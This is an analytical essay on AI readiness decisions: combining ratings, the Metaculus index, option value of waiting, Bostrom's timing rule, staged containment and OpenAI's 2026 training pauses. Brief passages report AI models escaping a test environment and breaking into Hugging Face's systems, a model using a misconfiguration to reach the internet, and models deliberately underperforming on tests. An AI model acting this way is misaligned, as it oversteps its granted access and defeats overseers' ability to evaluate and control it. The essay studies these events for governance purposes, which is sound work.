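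## Combining ratings that disagree

An assessor who rates the technology, the safety research and the institutions will usually get three different ratings. The people who asked her want one answer, so she needs a rule for combining the ratings, and her choice of rule can affect that answer more than the ratings do.

Suppose she scores a field out of 100 and gives it 90 for technical maturity, 40 for safety research and 30 for institutional preparedness. These figures are invented. Four common rules give four different verdicts:

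| Rule | Verdict | Verdict if maturity rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, with equal weights | 53 | 57 |
| Lowest rating | 30 | 30 |
| Separate gates, each at 50 | Fails on safety and institutions | Fails on safety and institutions |
| Joint probability, reading the ratings as independent probabilities | 11% | 12% |

A minister who hears "53 out of 100" will probably think the field is about halfway ready, but if she hears "11 percent", she will probably want to stop it.

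### What each rule assumes

The weights in an average determine how much a high rating can make up for a low one. With equal weights, one extra point of maturity makes up for one missing point of safety. If maturity gets 60 percent of the weight and the other two ratings get 20 percent each, the average rises to 68. If maturity gets 20 percent and the others get 40 percent each, it falls to 46. If the pass mark is 50, whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether the field passes.

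Averaging ratings makes sense only when a high one can make up for a low one. A university that just wants clever students can let a good mark in history make up for a poor one in chemistry. But a model's skill at programming doesn't make up for a government hearing about a break-in twelve weeks late, so it doesn't make sense to average those two ratings.

Using the lowest rating as the overall rating, as GAO does for groups of technologies, prevents high ratings from offsetting low ones. This requires comparable scales, since 30 for institutions is only worse than 40 for safety if both scales measure something like the distance from what the step requires. It also gives a field rated 30 only for institutions the same overall rating as a field rated 30 on everything, which needs far more work.

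With separate gates, each minimum can use its own scale, such as rung 4 for deception and 18 hospitals out of 20 for recovery. A failed gate also shows what to fix. However, adding gates makes it more likely that a ready field will fail by mistake. If each gate has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing a ready field, and the errors are independent, three gates will stop that field 27 percent of the time and ten gates will stop it 65 percent of the time. That may be acceptable when the harm from going ahead too early is severe.

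A gate also needs somebody with the power to enforce it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed American framework in which CAISI, a government body that tests AI models, must evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The gate's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. If five companies each released a model every two months and CAISI could evaluate 20 a year, ten of the year's 30 models would reach the public without a finished evaluation.

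The assessor has to restate her ratings as probabilities before she can use the joint probability, because a safety score of 40 out of 100 is not a 40 percent chance. Suppose she puts the chance that the model works as intended at 90 percent, that the safety methods hold at 40 percent, and that the institutions cope at 30 percent. If the three are independent and all of them are necessary, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 11 percent.

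If we don't assume the three conditions are independent, the probability that all of them hold could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent. It is 30 percent only if the other two conditions hold in every case where the institutions cope, so using the lowest rating as the overall rating assumes the most favourable case.

The conditions may not all be necessary either. If the institutions could shut down a misbehaving model before it did serious harm, the field would need either the safety methods or the institutions to work, but not both. The chance of at least one of them working is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58 percent, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 52 percent, compared with 11 percent when every condition was required. Before she multiplies anything, she should therefore write down what would happen if each condition failed alone.

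For a decision that could do severe harm, gates seem the best of the four rules, and the joint probability can help check how high to set them. A field that barely cleared three gates at 50 percent would have only a 12.5 percent chance of meeting all three conditions, if the conditions were independent. To raise that chance to 90 percent, each gate would have to be set at about 96.5 percent.

### The Metaculus AGI readiness index

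The best-known attempt to express readiness for general AI as one number is a weighted average from Metaculus, a website that combines the probabilities its users publish for future events. Hickman (2025) explained in *Announcing Indexes* that Metaculus wanted a way to forecast important questions that are hard to define precisely, such as whether we will be ready for AGI.

Metaculus developed the index in November 2024 at a workshop at The Curve, a conference on AI. It asked the participants to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and to name three questions they would put to an oracle about the world just before. They criticised one another's questions, partly over how much the answers would overlap, and each participant then had ten points to distribute. Eight questions came out on top. Two tied for first:

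- whether there would be legislation requiring compliance with responsible scaling policies, third-party auditing and transparency;
- whether there would be a public list of incidents related to AI safety.

The index runs from −100 to 100. Its author weights each question by how informative it is and gives it a direction, because a "yes" can be good or bad news. Hickman calls the result a weighted average but doesn't give the formula. In the simplest formula that fits this description, a question with probability *p* of a good answer scores 100 × (2*p* − 1), so a certain good answer scores 100, a certain bad one −100 and an even chance 0.

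Metaculus made up the data in the announcement's picture of the index and called the weights tentative, so the picture shouldn't be quoted as a forecast. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* page links to the current value, weekly change and current weights. In July 2026 Metaculus still listed the index as live, with eight questions.

The forecasts for individual questions are more informative than the total. Forecasters put the chance that a frontier model would be released in 2029 without outside testing for dangerous capabilities at 60 percent in October 2025 and 75 percent by June 2026 (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). They gave an 11 percent chance that every frontier lab would be working with another on safety or alignment research at the start of 2030 (Metaculus, *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other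 frontier*). In October 2025, they gave a 58.5 percent chance that the US government would keep a public incident list (Metaculus, 2025, *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents related to*). Each question had only a few dozen forecasters.

We can use these three to see how much the weights matter. By the simple formula, the incident list scores 17, outside evaluation −50 and collaboration −78. With equal weights the average is −37. If the incident list gets eight points out of ten and the others one each, the average is about +1. The forecasts are the same in both cases, but one total suggests a field badly unprepared and the other a field on the fence. (The dates differ and five questions are missing, so neither figure estimates the real index.)

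Such an index still has advantages. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, an essay on a similar index for American democracy, points out that anyone can see the questions and how they fit together. The index can also change before events do. If the forecast probability of an audit law climbed from 10 to 50 percent over a year, the index would rise even though no law had passed. In 2030, Metaculus can check the forecasts against what happened, which nobody can do with a panel's letter grades.

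The main remaining worry in the essay is who chooses the questions. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, chose the 39 questions for the democracy index, which is their unweighted average. In a comment under Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025), a reader accused the group of choosing events that would make one administration look bad. Metaculus replied that the group had also harshly criticised the other side. Equal weighting doesn't settle this dispute, because a subject with ten questions still counts ten times as much as a subject with one.

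In the AGI index, a total near zero could mean that forecasters are unsure about all eight questions, or that they are certain of four good answers and four bad ones. A good answer may also mean little, since a government could keep a public list of incidents and leave most incidents off it.

The published questions also don't share the workshop's assumption that AGI would arrive in 2030. They cover what will be true in 2029 or at the start of 2030, whether or not AGI is close. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2030. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the government will be keeping an incident list by then if AGI is that close, and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. Her forecast is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50, or 58 percent, although her answer to the workshop's question is 90 percent. Using the forecast as the answer to the workshop's question gives too low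 a number here, but it could give too high a number for a safeguard that companies drop when a race gets close.

Weights can have a better basis than votes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), including Hickman, tested a way to find the questions whose answers would tell experts most about a larger question. They tested it on AI risk. For example, an expert might put the chance of an AI disaster at 10 percent. She would change that to 4 percent if an audit law passed and 16 percent if it didn't. Her forecast would change only to 9 or 11 percent depending on whether there was an incident list. If she thinks each outcome equally likely, the law should get about six times the weight of the list, because it would move her forecast by six points rather than one. This method needs a clearly defined disaster to forecast, whereas Metaculus designed its indexes partly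 to avoid having to define the larger question.

### Ratings that expire

Raising the maturity rating to 100 improves two of the four verdicts in the first table and worsens none. But a more capable model can do more damage, and it can also make the other two ratings wrong.

It can do this to a safety rating by making the method behind it less effective. Monitoring a model by reading its reasoning worked on OpenAI's earlier models but less well on Astra, even though the monitors had not gotten worse.

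Institutional ratings can expire in the same way. In the invented drill for an escaped model, the shutdown order came at hour 14, ten hours before the copy could spread. If the next model can spread in 12 hours, the same order would come two hours too late, and the country would be less prepared even though its agency performed as well as before.

Ratings can also share an error when they depend on the same people. Most safety results come from developers' own tests. If staff are afraid to report a bad result, their silence will make both the company's safety rating and any rating of its institutions that relies on its reports too high.

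A more capable model can make some problems worse and others better. For example, Anthropic's automated researchers found methods for correcting known failures, and a stronger model might find better ones. The assessor therefore has to rate each problem again, because no formula can derive the new ratings from the old ones.

She could extend the safety ladder's rule for new models to every rating that depends on the model's abilities, marking each one "no evidence" until somebody repeats the test. Some ratings would still apply. For example, a hospital's ability to restore its records from backups doesn't depend much on which model helped the criminals, unless that model can also reach the backups.

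In the example, the new model would leave the maturity rating at 100 and remove the ratings of 40 and 30. Under gates, missing evidence counts as a fail, so the field isn't ready. The average can't be calculated, but having no average is less misleading than an average of 57.

### Comparing speeds

Whether a field is on track, in Brundage's sense, also depends on how fast the requirements rise, because the field can improve every year and still fall behind. Suppose its safety rating is 40 and rises by 5 points a year, while the minimum needed for the latest models is 50 and rises by 10. After a year the rating is 45 and the minimum is 60, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 15.

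METR's time horizons allow a rough comparison with the speed of lawmaking. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. At one doubling every four months, a rate between the two that METR reported in January 2026, horizons would be eight times longer when a law came into force than when it passed a year earlier. Legislators who wrote the law for models with 16-hour horizons would be regulating models with 128-hour horizons, which can complete tasks that take a skilled person about three working weeks, with a 50 percent success rate. If writing the law also took a year, horizons would grow by a factor of 64 between the start of drafting and the law coming into force.

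This assumes the trend continues, which nobody can guarantee. At METR's slower rate of one doubling every 196 days, horizons would grow about 3.6 times in a year, and at its faster rate of one every 89 days, they would grow about 17 times. The ceiling on METR's tasks would make it hard even to check whether the trend had held. A model with eight times the horizon also isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous.

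The comparison is still a reason for legislators to word the law carefully. A list of today's models' abilities may be out of date before the law takes effect, but a requirement to evaluate every new model afresh stays relevant at any of these speeds, provided the evaluators can keep up. To judge whether a country is on track, an assessor should therefore ask how long its institutions take to respond and how much the models improve in that time.

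### When assessors disagree about one rating

So far each rating has had a single value, but the people who know most about a technology often disagree about what that value should be. An organisation then has to decide whose judgement counts. The *Challenger* launch shows that deciding wrongly can be disastrous.

The engineers who warned about the rubber seals worked for Morton Thiokol. On the evening of 27 January 1986, in a telephone conference with NASA, the company recommended not launching if the seals were colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), their temperature on the coldest flight so far. NASA's managers objected strongly, and Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and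 Thiokol told NASA it recommended the launch. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed it.

The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know Thiokol had first advised against launching.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that people at NASA had put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher figures and the managers gave the very low ones. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

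The shuttle's record was almost no help in deciding between the engineers' estimate and the managers'. It had flown 24 missions without losing a vehicle. That record was almost certain if the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as the managers believed, but it still had a 79 percent chance if the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers believed. Somebody who started out thinking that the two groups were equally likely to be right should still have given the engineers a 44 percent chance after all 24 flights.

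The ordinary average of the engineers' estimate, 1 in 100, and the other group's, 1 in 100,000, is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which forecasters often use for probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200. If one of the groups is right, and each is equally likely to be, the ordinary average gives the correct risk for the next flight. But reporting only an average would hide the disagreement, which was the best reason to inspect the seals. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

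For AI, the people closest to the evidence should do the rating, along with somebody who gains nothing from going ahead. Thiokol's managers had an important customer waiting on the line, and a developer's safety staff face similar pressure from a release date and from colleagues who own shares in the company.

Somebody must also have the authority to overrule the raters, since otherwise one anxious engineer could ground every flight. But that person should overrule the recommendation and leave the rating alone. Thiokol's managers replaced "don't launch" with "launch", so the officials at the top saw no disagreement. If the managers had passed on the engineers' objection with their own reasons for rejecting it, NASA could have weighed both. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and this is much more dangerous if nobody else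 finds out.

The record of a decision should therefore include

- each assessor's rating, written down before the discussion starts;
- the evidence for it, and the exact version of the model it applies to;
- the name of anyone who overruled a rating, with the reasons;
- what the dissenters expect to go wrong, in enough detail for somebody to check later;
- confirmation that the person making the final decision has read all of this.

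Writing down the dissenters' predictions takes a few minutes and helps the organisation learn whose judgement to trust. If the dissenters have warned of ten disasters and none has happened, the next manager has some reason to discount the eleventh warning, though not much if they gave each disaster only a 1 percent chance.

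## Deciding whether to proceed, wait or go in stages

A failed gate is a reason not to take a step now, but it doesn't determine whether the company should wait a month, wait ten years or take a smaller step. Even a step that passes every gate may be worth postponing if the company would learn something important in the meantime.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A developer who waits a year can still build then, but can't bring back the wilderness after building. Waiting keeps both choices open until people know more about what the area is worth. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value". It exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

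Take a company whose new model is either safe or dangerous. Releasing it brings a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and nobody can reverse the loss. The company puts the chance of danger at 8 percent. Releasing the model now is worth

0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100 = 1.2

That is positive, so a company that compared only "release" with "never release" would go ahead. But suppose that a year's delay would reveal whether the model is safe, and would cost 2, in the sense that a safe model released a year late brings a gain of only 8. The company would then release a safe model and scrap a dangerous one, so waiting is worth

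0.92 × (10 − 2) + 0.08 × 0 = 7.36

If the company learns nothing during the year, it still faces an 8% chance of losing 100, but success is now worth only 8. Releasing the model after the delay is worth 0.92 × 8 − 0.08 × 100, or −0.64. The company therefore had no reason to wait and would have done better to release the model at the start, even though the danger hasn't changed.

Most delays provide only partial information. If a year of testing would catch half of all dangerous models and never fail a safe one, waiting is worth 0.92 × 8 − 0.04 × 100, or 3.36. Because the possible loss is ten times the possible gain, even a poor test can justify the delay. Waiting beats immediate release if the test catches more than about 23 percent of dangerous models.

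Option value is especially helpful when people disagree about the odds of danger. Releasing now is worth more than nothing only if the chance of danger is below about 9 percent, so a director who puts it at 8 percent and one who puts it at 10 will vote differently. But if a delay would reveal whether the danger is real, waiting is better than releasing now at any chance above about 2 percent, so directors who put it at 5 and 50 percent can both vote for the delay. They still have to agree that the delay will be informative, but that is often easier to judge than the danger.

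The argument also depends on the loss being irreversible. If the company could spot the trouble and withdraw the model after losing only 5, releasing now would be worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 5, or 8.8, which is more than waiting is worth. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the loss would exceed 23. So a company can have good reason to release a model on its own servers, where it can shut the model down, while withholding its files.

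### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether people learn anything by waiting depends on where the information comes from. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that might cause a disaster. Each sector of the economy chooses when to adopt it, and some sectors can't go back to the old technology. People learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology, and the longer they go without bad news, the more confident they become that it is safe.

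The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. If the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt *more slowly*, because the technology would do more damage by the time anyone learned of the problem. Companies adopt too quickly when other people would bear some of the damage.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, questioned the assumption about learning in a 2024 paper. If people discover a technology's harms only by using it, a slower rollout also slows the discovery. He found that this generally favours faster adoption, especially when users can later give the technology up. Delay can then leave people worse off, because they go without the benefits and learn nothing more about the harms.

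The earlier example can show the difference. Suppose that a year in the laboratory would reveal nothing, but that a year's trial with one customer in a hundred would reveal whether the model is safe. If the harm is proportional to the number of customers, a dangerous model would do harm of 1 during the trial instead of 100. Ignoring the small gain from the trial itself, the plan is worth

0.92 × 8 − 0.08 × 1 = 7.28

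This is almost as good as a delay that reveals the truth without exposing anyone. But if a single customer could do all the damage, for instance by using the model to make a pathogen, a dangerous model could cause the full loss of 100 during the trial. The plan would then be worth −0.64, the same as a year's delay that reveals nothing.

The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of harm. Laboratory tests can't show what happens when 500 banks use the same model to judge loan applications, so a trial at five banks would be a sensible way to learn. But a developer should find out whether its model can plan an attack on a power station before customers use it, because that can be tested in a laboratory.

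Gans's argument also holds only if harms appear quickly and people are looking for them. Millions of households used CFC refrigerators for decades without learning anything about the ozone layer. Buying them faster would only have put more CFCs in the air by the time chemists worked out the problem.

### Choosing without probabilities

All of these calculations start from a probability, such as the 8 percent chance of danger. Under deep uncertainty, people may not agree on any figure, so decision theorists have proposed rules that don't need one.

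The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret in 1951. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result that was possible in the circumstances. The decision-maker finds the largest regret that each choice could lead to, and picks the choice for which it is smallest. For the model that might be dangerous, the regrets are as follows:

| Choice | Regret if the model is safe | Regret if it is dangerous | Largest regret |
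|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Never release | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Waiting is the best option by a wide margin. If the year would reveal nothing, the rule favours never releasing the model, because a regret of 10 is smaller than a regret of 100. That choice gives up an expected gain of 1.2. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the result would be the same even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a billion.

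The same feature can also lead to reckless decisions. If a safe model would bring a gain of 200 instead of 10, the largest regret is 200 from never releasing it and 100 from releasing it now, so between those two choices the rule favours release even if the model is almost certainly dangerous. Anyone who can persuade the others to imagine a larger benefit or disaster can therefore change the decision without evidence that it is likely.

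The more familiar precautionary principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm. This version only rules out one excuse for inaction. A stronger version forbids a step until someone has shown that it is safe, but testing can hardly ever rule out rare disasters.

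Precaution against one danger can expose people to another. Japan stopped its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and burned more fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. In 2019 Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered the deaths from the accident. Someone who argues for holding back general AI as a precaution likewise has to count the people who would die of diseases it might have cured.

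### Bostrom's timing rule

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The patient may die during surgery, but she will certainly die without it. Waiting for a better surgeon may help her, but only if she lives long enough to have the operation.

He considers only the people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they would live another 40 years on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choices are to launch it now or never, launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *r*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *r* is the chance of catastrophe,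 which means any risk below about 97 percent.

The choice is more interesting when safety research can reduce the risk over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. If people launch superintelligence at time *T*, the expected number of years that someone alive today has left is

*V*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*m*₀*t*) d*t* + e^(−*m*₀*T*) × (1 − *r*(*T*)) / *m*₁

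The integral counts the years before the launch. The rest is the chance that she is still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/*m*₁ years she can then expect. To find the best time, differentiate with respect to *T* and set the result to zero. After cancelling the factor e^(−*m*₀*T*), which every term contains, this gives

1 − *m*₀(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ − *r*′/*m*₁ = 0

where *r*′ is the yearly change in the risk. Multiplying by *m*₁ and rearranging gives the rule:

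−*r*′ = *m*₀(1 − *r*) − *m*₁

The left side is the benefit of waiting, which is the yearly fall in the risk. The right side is the harm. In a year of waiting, a share *m*₀ of people die, and a launch would have saved them with probability 1 − *r*. The small term *m*₁ is subtracted because the year of waiting is also a year of life. People should wait as long as the left side is larger, and launch when the two sides are equal.

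With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk of 20 percent, the loss from waiting is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points a year. If safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the risk initially falls by about 2.1 points a year, so waiting is only just worthwhile. The two rates become equal after 8.1 months. If research removes 50 percent of the remaining risk each year, the risk initially falls by nearly 14 points a year, and the best wait is 2.6 years.

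The risk left at launch is about 19 percent in one case and 3 percent in the other. A 19 percent chance of killing everyone is slightly worse than the odds in one round of Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because a healthy player can decline to play, whereas everyone alive today is going to die anyway.

Under the rule, the level of risk at which to launch doesn't depend on the initial risk. Someone who starts from Irving's figure of 50 percent, and expects it to fall by 10 percent a year, would wait 9.4 years instead of eight months and then launch at the same 19 percent. The pace of research has a less obvious effect. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people facing a 20 percent risk launch immediately if research removes only 1 percent of it a year, because waiting achieves so little. If research removes 99 percent a year, they wait just nine and a half months,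 because by then nearly all of the risk is gone.

Bostrom also tries giving less weight to later years of life. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the rule keeps its form, but *m*₀ and *m*₁ each increase by 0.03. Centuries of extra life then count for much less relative to the years people can already expect. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the wait from 8.1 months to 2.6 years and lowers the risk at launch to about 15 percent. When the risk falls by 50 percent a year, discounting leaves the wait at about 2.6 years, because the speed of the research largely determines how long to wait.

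### What the timing rule leaves out

The result depends mainly on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it gave people 60 more years instead of the 40 they would have without it, perhaps because it cured many diseases but not ageing, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent. Putting *m*₁ = 1/60 into the rule also lengthens the wait from eight months to nearly eleven years.

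The assumption of a constant death rate also affects the result. If 1 in 40 people died every year, about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die annually. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 1 person in 132. A constant rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan but places too many deaths in the next few years, because most people alive today have decades left. At the lower rate, fewer people die during the wait, and the eight months become about eleven years. The right figure is somewhat shorter, since the people now alive would be older by then and dying at a higher rate, but it is still years rather than months.

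The first two rows below are Bostrom's results, and the others apply his rule with one number changed. Each cell shows the wait, followed by the risk at launch, if the initial risk is 20 percent.

| Assumption | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 8.1 months, 19% | 2.6 years, 3% |
| Later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years, 15% | 2.6 years, 3% |
| Success gives people 60 years instead of 1,400 | 10.8 years, 6% | 4.1 years, 1% |
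| The world's present death rate, 1 in 132 | 11.3 years, 6% | 4.4 years, 1% |

The other main objection is that Bostrom's analysis counts only existing people. A catastrophe would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and he deliberately leaves those lives out. He notes that his earlier work found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

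For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, the rule leaves out ordinary deaths, and the downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000 each year. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, she would wait 29 years and launch at a risk just below 1 percent. She could agree with Bostrom about every fact and still launch 28 years later than he would.

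The best launch date varies even among people alive today. An 80-year-old with a 1 in 20 chance of dying this year would gain from an immediate launch in the basic case. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a death rate as low as the one she would have after a successful launch, so she loses almost nothing by waiting another year. Bostrom points out these conflicts and adds that people who are poor or ill should also prefer an earlier launch. A single date for the whole world would therefore impose a risk on many people that they would be wise to refuse.

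Finally, nobody can supply the rule's inputs. Researchers can show that a method has reduced deception in one model, but no one knows how to convert a set of such results into a yearly fall in the chance of catastrophe. The rule is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for choosing a date. Two people who want different dates can use it to work out whether they disagree about the risk, the speed of research, the benefits or whose lives count.

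### When to pause

Developers can delay before they build general AI, or after they build it but before they release it. Bostrom thinks the later delay is usually more useful, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing from weaker ones. He expects this research to progress rapidly for some weeks or months, then more slowly for about a year, and then with diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it.

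This plan assumes that during the pause researchers can contain the system, nobody steals it, and competitors don't release their own versions. If studying the system also gives it opportunities to escape, the weeks when researchers learn fastest are also dangerous. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

He also models safety tests, where the answer is a policy for responding to evidence instead of a date. At the start, the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven figures from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. Its chance of failing each test is equal to its risk. If the system passes one test, a decision-maker who updates correctly lowers her average estimate to about 20 percent. A second pass lowers it to about 12 percent, if nothing else has changed. Two passes are good evidence that the system isn't terrible, but the remaining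 risk is still far higher than anybody would accept from an aircraft.

The policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests, and to keep working on it if it keeps failing them. Bostrom finds that this does better than launching on the best fixed date. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### Matching containment to risk

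Going in stages is a way to collect such evidence while limiting the damage. Molecular biologists tried it in the 1970s, when they learned how to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a human gut bacterium. He put off the experiment after colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause the most worrying kinds of experiment until scientists had discussed the hazards.

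In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA experiments. They did not know how dangerous the experiments were, but they agreed that most should continue, with containment that matched the estimated risk of each. The lowest level required only ordinary good laboratory practice. At the highest level, researchers would work behind airlocks, in rooms kept at low pressure so that air flowed in and not out. They would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would require two separate barriers to fail. A few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes, were to wait because no existing containment was good enough.

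In 1976, the American government turned these recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. As scientists did more experiments and found no sign of the hazards they had feared, it relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s.

The biologists could therefore begin without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. They only had to rank the experiments roughly by risk and require more protection for the riskier ones, and they could correct the ranking later. But their success is hard to interpret, because the hazards may never have existed, in which case any rules would have appeared to work. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the editing of human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier but meant the conference produced no guidance on either.

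Containment is harder with AI than with bacteria, because an AI model may deliberately look for a way out, and a stronger model may be better at finding flaws in its containment. Developers who match containment to a model's estimated ability have to allow for the estimate being too low, which is most likely when the model can deliberately do badly on a test.

The size of each stage also matters. By the rule of three, a model that handles *n* requests without a serious failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3/*n*. After a trial with no failures, a stage of the same size could therefore have up to about three failures, a stage ten times as large about 30, and a stage a thousand times as large about 3,000. A company that would accept 30 wrong invoices but not 3,000 should make the next stage at most ten times as large as the trial, then check again before expanding further. If even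 one failure would be a catastrophe, going in stages doesn't make the first stage safe, and the company has to rely on containment or on an argument about how the model works.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should concentrate on what happens outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They prefer policies that build resilience, the ability of societies to absorb harm and recover from it, over policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

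Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually has no information about what the user will do with it, but the email provider can see that the same message has gone to 50,000 strangers. They think defences often belong at this later point, where there is more information. They also want governments to collect reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

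"AI as Normal Technology" argues against restricting AI to a few companies, partly because of uncertainty. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic controls would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems, so one flaw could affect everyone. Incident reports and better email filters are useful whether or not AI turns out to be normal, which makes them good choices for a government that doesn't know which to expect.

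Resilience is not a substitute for waiting, however. Hospitals that can't restore their records need months to fix that, and delaying the release of the model that threatens them may give them the time. Resilience also requires survivors who can learn from the failure. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the sudden arrival of an uncontrollable superintelligence unlikely, but a good recovery plan will do little to reassure readers who think it is likely.

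Slow adoption doesn't protect people from a model that its developer is still testing, because the model can cause harm without any customer adopting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

That attack and later incidents led OpenAI to wait several times. The waits were short, but each had the parts that any decision to wait needs: a trigger, a scope and a condition for proceeding.

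| | Training pause announced in August | Training pause in September | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber abilities | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | The model did worse than its predecessor at honesty and at staying within its authority |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Training and internal use of the most capable models | One release |
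| Condition for going on | New security and monitoring requirements | Confidence in additional safeguards | Meeting the company's standard for release |
| What followed | The large run restarted on 28 August | Training resumed on 1 October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The August decision had two causes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, stated that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in its own policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the policy required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. The company thus acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the Critical level. By September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

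OpenAI's pause in training was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release, while its largest planned run stayed on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Continuing the smaller runs may have been sensible, because the company needed small runs to check whether its new safeguards worked.

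Some of the conditions for resuming were specific enough that an outsider could, in principle, check them. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. It also monitors training that uses tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. Going ahead safely therefore places a continuing burden on the company, probably a larger one than the two weeks did.

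OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted once the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI also released Astra in stages. Most customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got its full cybersecurity abilities, with access to be extended to more defenders later. Limiting who can use a dangerous ability makes sense when one malicious user could do most of the harm.

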